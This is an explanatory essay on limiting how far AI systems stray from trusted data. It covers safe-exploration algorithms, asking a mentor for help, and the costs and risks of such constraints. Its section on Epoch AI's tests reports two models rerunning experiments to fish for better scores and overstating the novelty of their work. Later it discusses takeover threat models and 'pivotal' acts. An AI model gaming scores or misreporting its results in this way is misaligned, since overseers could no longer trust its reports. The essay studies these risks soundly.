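Both results are also counterexamples, which may be easier for AI to find than proofs. Gowers first misheard the unit distance news as a proof of the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a computer might stumble on a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. But he saw no sign that progress was about to level off, and he expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

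A proof can resolve a problem without teaching people much, and no checker measures how much it teaches. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to whether the unit distance proof teaches people something, because it shows how much number theory can contribute to geometry but introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Later work may draw more from it. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a paper from the same month that disproves another well-known conjecture, cites the nine mathematicians' account.

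### Molecules that only an experiment can judge

No program can prove that a molecule cures an infection. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (2025), Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the Broad Institute, used generative models to design new antibiotics. They built molecules around one promising chemical fragment to target the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, and let the models generate any chemically plausible molecule to target *Staphylococcus aureus*.

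| Search | Molecules generated | Shortlisted | Made and tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built around a fragment (gonorrhoea) | about 7 million | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Free generation (*S. aureus*) | over 29 million | about 90 | 22 | 6 |

The best molecule from each search also worked in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against a skin infection caused by drug-resistant *S. aureus*.

The researchers discarded candidates that looked like existing antibiotics, because bacteria may already resist those. This is the opposite of imposing an applicability domain, and it means the molecules that worked are structurally distinct from known antibiotics. They aren't necessarily as far from the training data, which also included many molecules that aren't antibiotics. A model could have learned from those what an unusual structure does.

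Seven successes out of 24 is a high rate for drug discovery, and it suggests that predictions about unfamiliar molecules have some value. But the 24 were only about one in 1.5 million of the molecules generated. Predictive models had picked them, and chemists had managed to make them. In the fragment search, suppliers could make only two of the 80 shortlisted molecules. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have worked. The two searches aren't a fair test of confinement, since they had different targets and one tested only two molecules.

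The study also leaves open whether the molecules are safe in people, reach the infection at a tolerable dose and keep working once bacteria adapt. These are the most important questions about the drugs, and many drug candidates fail on them. The experiments were a trustworthy check on the claim that these molecules kill these bacteria in a dish and in mice, but each further claim needs its own experiment.

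The value of searching far from the data depends on how the results are checked. A rejected proof wastes almost nothing, so a system can try a million of them. A failed molecule has to be synthesized and assayed before anyone knows it failed, and a failure in a human trial can injure someone. The slower and more dangerous the check, the more a laboratory has to rely on its model to decide what to check, and the more useful it is to limit the search.

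### Tests that found little originality

AI systems have done much worse when researchers measured them against a single innovation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

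GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. More generous scoring put the figure at 35% but ignored how much the method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups overstated the work's novelty.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. This is the winner's curse again, caused by noise instead of a model's errors. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. The models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Experimental testing protects against false discoveries only if someone other than the optimizer controls how often the test is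 run and which results are reported.

A lack of new ideas explains only part of the shortfall. SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still failed to match the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the original paper. These results therefore reflect both originality and execution, and they cover a single invention.

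In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

Systems with these habits have also solved famous problems, which is possible partly because reusing ideas is compatible with discovery. The evaluator METR (2026) studied records in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and classified the ideas behind them as invented, adapted or imported. By those definitions, the unit distance proof would probably count as adapted, since it builds on existing work with a significant change. Sol's method also drew on existing work but achieved little, so an idea's origin is a poor guide to how useful it will be.

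The number of attempts matters too. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, observes that AI has done its best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A system that solves 2% of the problems it tries will usually fail on any one of them, but it will solve about ten out of 500. An exact checker can reject the other 490 attempts without anyone reading them. Epoch AI's test had one target, and its researchers had to check each submission's claims by hand.

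### Can machine learning produce strong novelty?

Some philosophers doubt in principle that machine learning can produce the more radical kinds of novelty. Emanuele Ratti argues that machine learning in molecular biology can extend existing theory but can't change the concepts behind it, because biologists use those concepts to label the training data and interpret the results. Florian Boge allows that machine learning might prompt a conceptual shift, but only if people with the right unusual ideas are there to interpret what the model found. People who worry about support constraints similarly think that what goes into a system limits how new its results can be.

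Heather Champion replies to both in *Strong Novelty Regained*. A label identifies a phenomenon without explaining it. In one case, researchers trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. They already knew what an aftershock was, but not what determines its location. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.849. Researchers then identified three physical quantities that account for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. The network exposed a large gap in the theory even though the phenomenon already had a familiar label.

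Champion also argues that a change of concepts is only one of five kinds of strong novelty. A result can be strongly novel if it overturns a firm expectation, greatly reduces uncertainty about which ideas are useful, makes people aware of a possibility they had never considered, or comes from data with little use of existing theory about the phenomenon.

In quantum optics, Krenn and colleagues had a program search through arrangements of crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts for ones that would produce complex entangled states of light. They expected two crystals, each good for three dimensions of entanglement, to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found an arrangement that gave ten. The researchers had not accounted for an additional event in which both crystals fire together. Physicists had used the underlying technique elsewhere, but never for this purpose.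 Because every part was familiar and the physics was well understood, the surprising result was well inside the region where a good model can be trusted.

Champion classifies results by how much they change what scientists believe or do next, not by how far they are from the data. The aftershock network made predictions about ordinary earthquakes, yet it sent research in a new direction. Some of the novelty that people want from AI therefore doesn't require leaving the support. This argument is weaker for the most radical kind of novelty. Champion thinks it plausible that neural networks form their own concepts, but more doubtful that those concepts will add to science, since people still have to interpret them. In the cases described here, people did much of the interpreting.

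### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies and researchers announce discoveries far more often than failed attempts, so the record can't show how often AI succeeds. METR (2026) makes this point about AI's contributions to AI research, and Wood makes it about mathematics, where many people have seen AI's claimed proofs turn out to be wrong. A writer in the newsletter Understanding AI guessed, in the comments on their own article, that OpenAI's models had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures they tried, but acknowledged that the evidence was poor.

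Lists of problems drawn up in advance are better evidence, because the unsolved problems stay on them. Epoch AI keeps a list of 50 and counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It excluded one solution whose authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. When Understanding AI covered the list, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

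Nobody has repeated any of these searches under a support constraint, so the record contains no figure for constraint loss. Researchers could measure it in mathematics. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. Researchers could run the same kind of test on a list of open problems, with and without a KL limit that keeps the model close to a trusted version of itself, and use a proof checker to count the solutions. The unit distance problem would no longer be a suitable test, because newer models' training data may include the solution.

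## Widening the permitted region step by step

The region a support constraint permits can grow if each new test shows that a little more of the space is safe. An optimizer can then end up far from the original data without ever taking a large step into the unknown. How much constraint loss this removes depends on whether a chain of safe steps leads to the good solutions.

### Certifying the neighbours of a safe option

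*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for improving something by trial and error when no trial may fall below a safety threshold. It needs at least one option already known to be safe and a limit on how steeply results can change between similar options.

Suppose a machine has one dial, and its safety margin is how far it stays above the threshold. At setting 0, an engineer measures a margin of 2. If the margin can't change by more than 0.5 per unit of the dial, it can't drop below zero within 4 units, so every setting up to 4 is safe. The engineer then tests setting 4 and measures a margin of 1, so every setting up to 6 is safe too.

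| Setting tested | Measured margin | Further units certified | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 7.75 |

In general, a test of option x certifies another option x′ if

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible result at x given the noise in the measurements, L is the steepest possible slope, d is the distance between the options, and h is the threshold.

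In this invented example, the true margin falls steadily and reaches zero at setting 8. Each test moves halfway from the current setting to 8, so the engineer keeps getting closer but never passes it. If the measurements can be off by 0.1, the expansion stops at about 7.6.

Now suppose the margin is negative between settings 8 and 11, then rises to 5 at setting 21, where the machine also performs best. No chain of certified steps can cross the gap, so the extra value at 21 is constraint loss that further tests cannot recover.

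A slope limit that is too high mostly slows the engineer down. With a limit of 1 instead of 0.5, the engineer would still approach setting 8, but would need 16 tests instead of 7 to get within 0.1 of it. A limit that is too low is dangerous. With a limit of 0.2, the first measurement would certify 10 units, including settings between 8 and 10 where the machine fails.

SafeOpt estimates results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error band for every option. It tests the certified option with the widest error band, choosing from those that might be the best and those whose results might extend the safe region. The second group matters because reaching a better region may require testing mediocre options first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that tested only the most promising certified options. The simpler method did worse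 on average because it sometimes skipped poor options at the edge of the safe region and got stuck.

### The best reachable option

Under its assumptions, SafeOpt guarantees with high probability that every option it tests is safe and that, after enough tests, it finds an option within a chosen tolerance of the best *reachable* one, meaning the best that any chain of certified steps could lead to. It doesn't guarantee finding the best option overall. Sui and colleagues point out that no safe method could, because a method with only imperfect measurements and a slope limit can't establish that anything outside the reachable set is safe.

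Their simulations show that the difference can matter. They used 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points on each and 100 tests per run. An ordinary optimizer with no safety rule found better options, on average, than the best reachable one, but it also tested a number of unsafe options, which SafeOpt very rarely did.

The number of tests needed could be a bigger problem than the barrier. The theorem's upper bound on that number grows in proportion to the number of reachable options, and halving the tolerance at least quadruples it. One dial with 100 settings gives 100 options, and ten such dials give 10²⁰. A smooth function can need far fewer tests than the bound.

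### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. The algorithm tuned a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre sideways and settle there. Two numbers determined how strongly the drone reacted to its position and speed. SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 combinations of these numbers, some of which were certain to make the drone crash, and it started from one that was stable but performed poorly.

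SafeOpt found a fast, smooth controller in 30 test flights of five seconds each. No flight fell below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimizer of the same type would have begun with an unstable setting, because its uncertainty was greatest there.

The researchers had to set the threshold below the performance of the controller they started with. Otherwise the starting margin would have been zero, and they could not have certified anything. Outside robotics, too, a rule that no trial may do worse than current practice leaves no room to explore, so anyone who widens a region this way has to accept some results worse than those they already have.

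The flights are better evidence for the procedure than for the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the slope limit with the Gaussian process's smoothness assumptions and used an error band of two standard deviations. The formula in Sui and colleagues' theorem would require a band of about 280 standard deviations for 30 tests with a 5% chance of failure, even on favourable assumptions about the function. With a band that wide, SafeOpt would hardly ever certify anything. The drone stayed safe because its behaviour changed smoothly and the researchers chose sensible settings.

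### Flight-envelope expansion

Aircraft makers followed a similar procedure long before SafeOpt. An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. Engineers predict the envelope from calculations and wind-tunnel tests. Test pilots then start at a moderate speed well inside it and work outwards in small steps.

One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing within seconds. At each test speed, the crew makes the structure vibrate, and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. This rate, called damping, is the safety margin. The engineers clear the next speed if damping matches their prediction. If damping is falling faster than predicted as speed increases, they correct their model before anyone flies faster.

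Flight testers have a physical model of what should happen at the next test point, so each flight tests the model as well as the aircraft. This lets them take larger steps than a slope limit alone would justify. They can also slow down if something starts to go wrong. But damping sometimes drops abruptly over a small range of speeds, which makes a reassuring trend at lower speeds misleading. Test teams therefore take smaller steps near the predicted limit, and the approved operating speed is lower than the highest speed they reached.

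### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

Being able to slow down suggests a way past the barrier. If danger builds up gradually during a trial, a system can try an uncertified option and abandon it in time. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt with this idea. It first explores as SafeOpt does. Then it learns which states of the machine (its positions and speeds) a known backup controller can recover from. Finally, it tries settings anywhere in the space and switches to the backup controller whenever the machine nears the edge of the recoverable states.

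The GoSafe experiment used a pole that a motor has to keep balanced upright on a rotating arm. The SafeOpt stage took 20 trials and found the best controller in the starting region. Another 100 trials mapped the recoverable states. In the wider search that followed, the backup controller had to cut most trials short, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region that SafeOpt could not have reached, and the pole never fell at any stage of the experiment.

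The best controller in the new region was only slightly better than the best one in the old region, so SafeOpt's constraint loss was small on this machine. GoSafe took more than 100 extra trials to remove it. A less cautious optimizer found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. That may be the better choice for a sturdy pendulum, but Baumann and colleagues note that so many failures would badly damage a more fragile robot.

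GoSafe is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if the best controller, while running normally, stays within the states that the system has learned to recover from. The backup would always stop a controller that reaches its goal by briefly passing through a state with no known way back, and that controller would look like a failure.

### Asking a mentor

Sometimes trying the wrong option even once does irreversible harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It may get trapped if it tries both, or miss the high reward if it tries neither. It needs information from another source, such as a mentor it can ask what to do.

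*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent of this kind. Like the Bayesian guardrail, it keeps many theories of the world, updates their probabilities, and loosens as evidence accumulates. It takes the most probable theories until they cover a share β of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to ask a mentor for help, it samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor according to their probabilities. If the mentor's expected result under those theories exceeds the worst case of the agent's plan by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every plan has a worst case of zero.

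Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event unless the mentor causes it first. For any event that has never happened, there is a theory that matches the true one except that all reward stops once the event happens. As long as the agent takes that theory into account, it assigns no value to causing the event.

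The probability that the agent ever breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true theory and c is the initial probability of the theory with the disaster added, divided by w. If c and w are both one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.999999%. The agent would need less pessimism if it first watched the mentor for a long time, because the true theory would then start with a higher probability.

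The proof applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad, so the agent is as reluctant to be the first to use a new kind of treatment as to be the first to cause an epidemic. Once the mentor has used the treatment and rewards have continued, that refutes the theory that predicted disaster, and the agent can use the treatment itself. The permitted region therefore grows each time the mentor sets a new precedent.

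The protection is stronger for events that are simple to describe. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a theory's probability, and the agent is already nearly certain of the truth. With a β of 99.999999%, it may ignore disasters that take more than about 27 bits to specify. The agent might therefore allow an intricate recombination of familiar steps, or an intricate mistake, while blocking something unprecedented but simple to describe.

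### How often the agent has to ask

Cohen and Hutter's bound on unprecedented events covers the agent's whole lifetime. Their results on performance and on asking for help hold only in the limit as time goes to infinity, with no bound on how long convergence takes. Computing the agent is practical only for very simple sets of theories. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, derive explicit rates. In their setting, each step carries some chance of an irreparable error, which the agent never observes, so it can learn only by asking for help.

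The analysis starts with an impossibility result. In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section provides no information about the next, so an agent that asks in only a minority of sections has to guess in the rest.

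The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary algorithm could learn, and if advice carries over between similar situations. This second assumption resembles SafeOpt's slope limit. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As the planned number of steps grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

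Both fall very slowly if a situation has many relevant features. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the bounds grow rather than how often a real system would ask.

| Features | Share of questions in a million steps, 2024 bound | Same, 2025 bound | Steps needed to bring the 2025 bound to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10²² |

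With ten features, the agent could still be asking about half the time after a million steps. A good description of the situation can reduce the number of features, but it has to treat cases as similar only when advice about one is safe for the other. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, applying advice about one spot to the other would be dangerous, so the description would have to treat them as dissimilar.

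In 2025, Plaut and colleagues also extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment.

### Can the agent surpass its mentor?

The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, not with the best possible policy, so they don't show that the agent will outperform the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that their agent can do so in at least one case. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, so it averages 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it averages more than 0.75.

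The agent gains by doing more consistently what the mentor already does some of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take.

The 2025 paper reports a stronger result by Kosoy. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, an agent can approach the best possible reward in the long run, although the proof assumes a limited number of situations and theories. The second condition can be demanding in practice. If the best action is as rare for the mentor as AlphaGo's move 37 was for human players, the agent might not see it even after asking the mentor 10,000 times in the same situation. The agent would also have to recognise that this unusual action was the best.

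An agent of this kind can therefore routinely use an insight that a mentor has only rarely, and it can learn more from a mentor who experiments than from one who always follows the rules. But it cannot arrive at an idea that no mentor would ever have, however long it learns.

### Rounds of design and testing

Laboratories can often widen the region without a mentor or a slope limit, because a failed test harms nobody. In each round, a model proposes designs, the laboratory makes and measures them, and researchers retrain the model on the results.

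Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* to improve an enzyme. They varied five strongly interacting positions in its active site, which allows 3.2 million variants. In three rounds, the yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%. The tests of single mutations would not have suggested the winning combination. A model fitted only to those tests could not have learned how the mutations interact, so better analysis of the first data could not have replaced the later measurements.

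In the GB1 experiment, models trained on variants with one or two mutations had no data on groups of three mutations. One such round, with a batch of 41 designs carrying ten mutations each, would cover at most 4,920 of these groups, out of about 190 million possible ones. Nearly all of the space would therefore remain as uncertain as before. But the new data would cover combinations near the designs the optimizer had chosen, which are the ones that matter for its next step.

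Rounds of this kind can also cross gaps. SafeOpt must never test an unsafe option, but a laboratory can include in every batch a few candidates that are unlikely to work. If one does work, the researchers have a starting point on the far side of the gap, and if none do, they have lost a little time and material.

The limiting step in drug design is often making the molecules. In *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025) expect cycles of automated design, synthesis and testing to improve predictive models by generating data specific to each project. But they describe automated chemistry as still in its infancy, apart from some types of reaction such as those used to make peptides. Without it, chemists often buy the closest molecule on sale instead of the one the model designed, so suppliers' catalogues act as a support constraint, though nobody chose it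 for safety. Suppliers offer more than a billion molecules, but estimates of the number of possible drug-like molecules start at 10³³.

van den Broek and colleagues also warn that small changes to a molecule can have large effects on its activity. A slope limit that allowed for this would have to be very high, and a test would then certify almost nothing. In the dial example, a limit of 20 instead of 0.5 would cut the first step from 4 units to 0.1. Chemists can still explore by trial and error, but they can't know in advance that the next molecule is safe.

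### People who learn from the system

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes. Real mentors learn, and they can learn from the system they supervise.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. They looked for patterns in its neural network that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were largely absent from human games. Then four top grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same type. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to measure the effect's size, but the result shows that some of a superhuman system's knowledge can pass to people.

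Go provides evidence on a larger scale. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to judge their quality. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' decisions improved markedly. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. The study is observational, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed, but the timing is consistent with players learning from the programs.

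A limit based on human behaviour widens as people learn, even if the rule stays the same. Suppose people choose a move one time in 10,000, but after studying it they choose it one time in ten. Before they studied it, a quantilizer that always played the move would have needed a guarantee weakened by a factor of 10,000. Afterwards, a factor of 10 is enough.

Human learning widens the permitted region safely only when people can independently check whether a new idea is good. Go players could examine a strange move with a program and try it in a game, risking only the loss of that game. If doctors began to copy an AI's unusual prescriptions without understanding or testing them, those prescriptions would also become likely under human behaviour, and a limit based on that behaviour would permit them. The original guarantee relied on people having a low rate of harm, and copying could raise that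 rate.

### Where small steps don't work

All of these methods need information about an option before anyone commits to it fully, and some options don't allow that.

Some actions can't be tried on a small scale. An organism that can reproduce in the wild may spread even from a very small release. A small trial can also differ in kind from full-scale use. An AI system might behave well with a small budget and badly with a large one, just as the hypothetical doctor behaved normally until the first blue wristband appeared. Raising the budget gradually would then reveal no problems until the step at which the behavior changed. Setting a slope limit means assuming that such jumps don't happen, and the trials can't confirm that assumption.

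Delay makes stepwise testing slow or misleading. The engineer in the dial example needed seven tests to get within 0.1 of the barrier, which would take 70 years if each result took ten years to appear. If the engineer moved the dial every month instead, they would take about 120 steps before seeing the full effect of the first. Laboratories often use earlier signs to predict harm instead of waiting, but these predictions can be wrong far from the data.

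Mentor-based methods handle delayed harm better. Cohen and Hutter's result on unprecedented events holds even if nobody recognises the catastrophe when it happens, because the agent avoids the event without having to see its effects. But if the mentor unknowingly does something whose harm appears decades later, the agent will treat it as a precedent.

When errors are irreversible, small risks at each step add up, as they did for the exploding bandit. SafeOpt's theorem covers the whole sequence of tests rather than each test separately, which is partly why its error bands are so wide.

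The remaining case is islands, safe regions separated from the permitted one, and nobody knows how common they are. Baumann and colleagues note that separate safe regions occur even in simple linear control systems. The unit distance problem was similar, since a mathematician who tried one number system after another would have seen no progress. But a barrier that completely blocks the way when only one setting can change may leave a way around when many can. More settings also mean more directions to test, so a safe path may exist without anyone finding it.

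A trustworthy model or an exact checker can justify crossing a gap that no series of safe trials can cross. Flight engineers do this on a small scale when they use a physical model to justify a larger step. If an action is irreversible and no such model exists, the remaining option is to rely on a mentor who already knows what to do. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is nearly always safe for some high-stakes use, it may be better not to use AI there at all.

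## Whether the loss is acceptable

Where no test, mentor or trustworthy model can widen the permitted region any further, people have to either bear the remaining constraint loss or lift the constraint. Suppose an unconstrained system yields 100 if it works, and its failure costs 10,000. A constrained system yields 60 with no risk. If p is the unconstrained system's chance of failure, it is the better choice only when

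100(1 − p) − 10,000p > 60,

which means that p must be below 40/10,100, or about 0.4%. In general, the break-even chance is L/(B + C), where L is the constraint loss, B is what the unconstrained system yields when it works, and C is the cost of its failure. These figures are invented, so the useful part is how the answer changes with them.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of failure |
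|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The constrained system yields 95 | 0.05% |
| The constrained system yields nothing | 1% |
| A failure costs only 1 | 40% |
| A failure costs 1 million | 0.004% |
| The constrained system also fails 1% of the time | 1.4% |

The value lost to the constraint matters far less here than the harm a failure would do. Even if the constraint destroys all the value, the break-even chance of failure rises only to 1%, because the harm from a failure is a hundred times the value of a success. If a failed attempt does almost no harm, as when an exact checker rejects a bad proof, a 40% failure rate is tolerable.

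It is hard to confirm that a system is below the break-even point. To be 95% confident that p is under 0.4%, a developer would need about 750 independent trials without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Running that many trials is feasible for a machine part, but not for a system whose failure would be a catastrophe.

### Why caution can be worth its price

In the example, a false alarm means a loss of 40, because people use the constrained system when the other would have worked. A missed danger means a loss of 10,060, so avoiding one disaster makes up for about 250 false alarms. Bengio relies on the same asymmetry in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). His AI, like the cautious guardrail in the bandit experiment, rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. He considers it tolerable for the AI to reject a safe action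 because it included a false theory of disaster, but if it leaves out the true theory, it can be confidently wrong about an action that kills people. He accepts that this caution may delay or reduce the reward.

The loss depends on where the AI sets its threshold. In this version, Bengio multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. A theory with a one-in-a-million probability that predicts certain disaster scores one in a million, so a threshold of 0.01% would allow the action. But the rule blocks an action only if a single theory scores above the threshold. If 500 separate theories each scored 0.005%, the rule would allow the action, although together they would put the risk at 2.5%, about six times the break-even chance.

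Bengio wants the AI to read the scientific literature so that it is less likely to miss a theory. It can describe a published theory briefly by citing it, so published theories start with more weight than new ones. If any plausible human theory predicts harm, the AI should then predict it too. It could still miss a danger nobody has thought of, and unprecedented actions are more likely than familiar ones to carry such dangers. The protection is therefore weakest for unprecedented actions, where the constraint also causes the greatest loss.

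The Scientist AI that Bengio and others proposed in 2025 would also be *non-agentic*. It would have no goals of its own and so no reason to look for a way around its guardrail, which should make the "no risk" in the example more realistic. People would decide what to do with its predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution by including, where feasible, more possible effects than will really occur. For human behaviour, which is hard to predict, they suggest that the model list a set of things people might do and that the verifier check the plan against every one. Suppose a delivery robot's model assumes that any pedestrian may step in any direction at any moment. The robot will often wait behind people who were never going to move, but nobody has to predict which way they will go.

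Dalrymple and colleagues don't describe their approach as accepting a large loss, and they expect systems built this way to remain competitive. They argue, in part, that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the consequences. If such prediction is possible, then so are sufficiently accurate world models. On this view, the region where a world model has been validated could grow as AI becomes more dangerous. The argument's weak point is that an AI might predict well in a way that people can't inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of human behaviour may not be interpretable, so they fall back on lists of possible behaviours.

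A proof of safety also leaves some risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and the plan has 100 steps, the chance of failure could be as high as 9.5%. Guaranteeing a chance of failure below 0.4% over the same 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.004%.

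### How much bounded systems can do

Defenders of narrow or "tool" AI dispute the figure of 60. They think systems that have limited tasks or only advise could provide most of the benefit, so the constrained system might yield 95. Dalrymple and colleagues propose uses that give this some support, including translating old software into a safer programming language, managing a data centre and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also credit Eric Drexler with an earlier design that splits an AI system into parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

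How much such systems can achieve depends on how value is divided between routine tasks and breakthroughs. Suppose AI could do 1,000 routine tasks worth 0.09 each and make one breakthrough worth 10. A system limited to the routine tasks would yield 90 of the 100 total. If the routine tasks were worth 0.01 each and the breakthrough 90, it would yield 10. In the laboratory tests, the support limit on glider wings excluded few acceptable designs, while a limit of two mutations would have excluded the best GB1 variant.

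Narrow tasks are easier to make safe partly because people can write down what safety means. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely do this for control systems, but that it gets harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. Their list includes an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. That task isn't really narrow, because checking the AI's proposals would require a trustworthy model of much of the planet.

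### Too safe to change the outcome

In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system too limited to be dangerous would also be too limited to stop other developers from building a dangerous one. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. Once the leading developer can build a system that could destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to do so within two years. He argues that a safe system that doesn't stop them would leave the world in as much danger as before.

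The first safe system would therefore have to do something large enough to stop the others, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal" use. To show how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't advocate it. He reasons that if a weak system were enough, people could already do the job without it. They can't, so the system would have to work out things that people don't know, and people couldn't check its plan by predicting the results themselves. The system also couldn't learn through thousands of failed attempts, because other people would notice the first one.

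This adds a term to the break-even calculation. Let R be the chance that, if people use only the constrained system, another developer's AI causes a disaster that a working unconstrained system would have prevented. The constrained system is then worth 60 − 10,000R, and the break-even chance becomes

(40 + 10,000R)/10,100.

| Risk from other developers (R) | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|
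| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 49.9% |

Once R is more than a few percent, the constraint loss of 40 hardly affects the answer. The unconstrained system is preferable roughly when it is less dangerous than the risk it removes. Yudkowsky thinks R is close to certain, which explains why he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task even if it had just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he also thinks p is close to certain with current methods. His argument therefore doesn't support lifting the constraint, because it implies that a constrained system wouldn't help and an unconstrained one would probably kill everyone.

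The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the idea that one act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that safe systems could lower the risk by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow. If R were 10% and ten such contributions each cut the remaining risk by a tenth, R would fall to 3.5%, although none would be decisive.

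Christiano also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects with many people. Support constraints restrict this kind of recombination much less than they restrict unfamiliar steps. He argues that in nearly every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could verify plans they couldn't have made.

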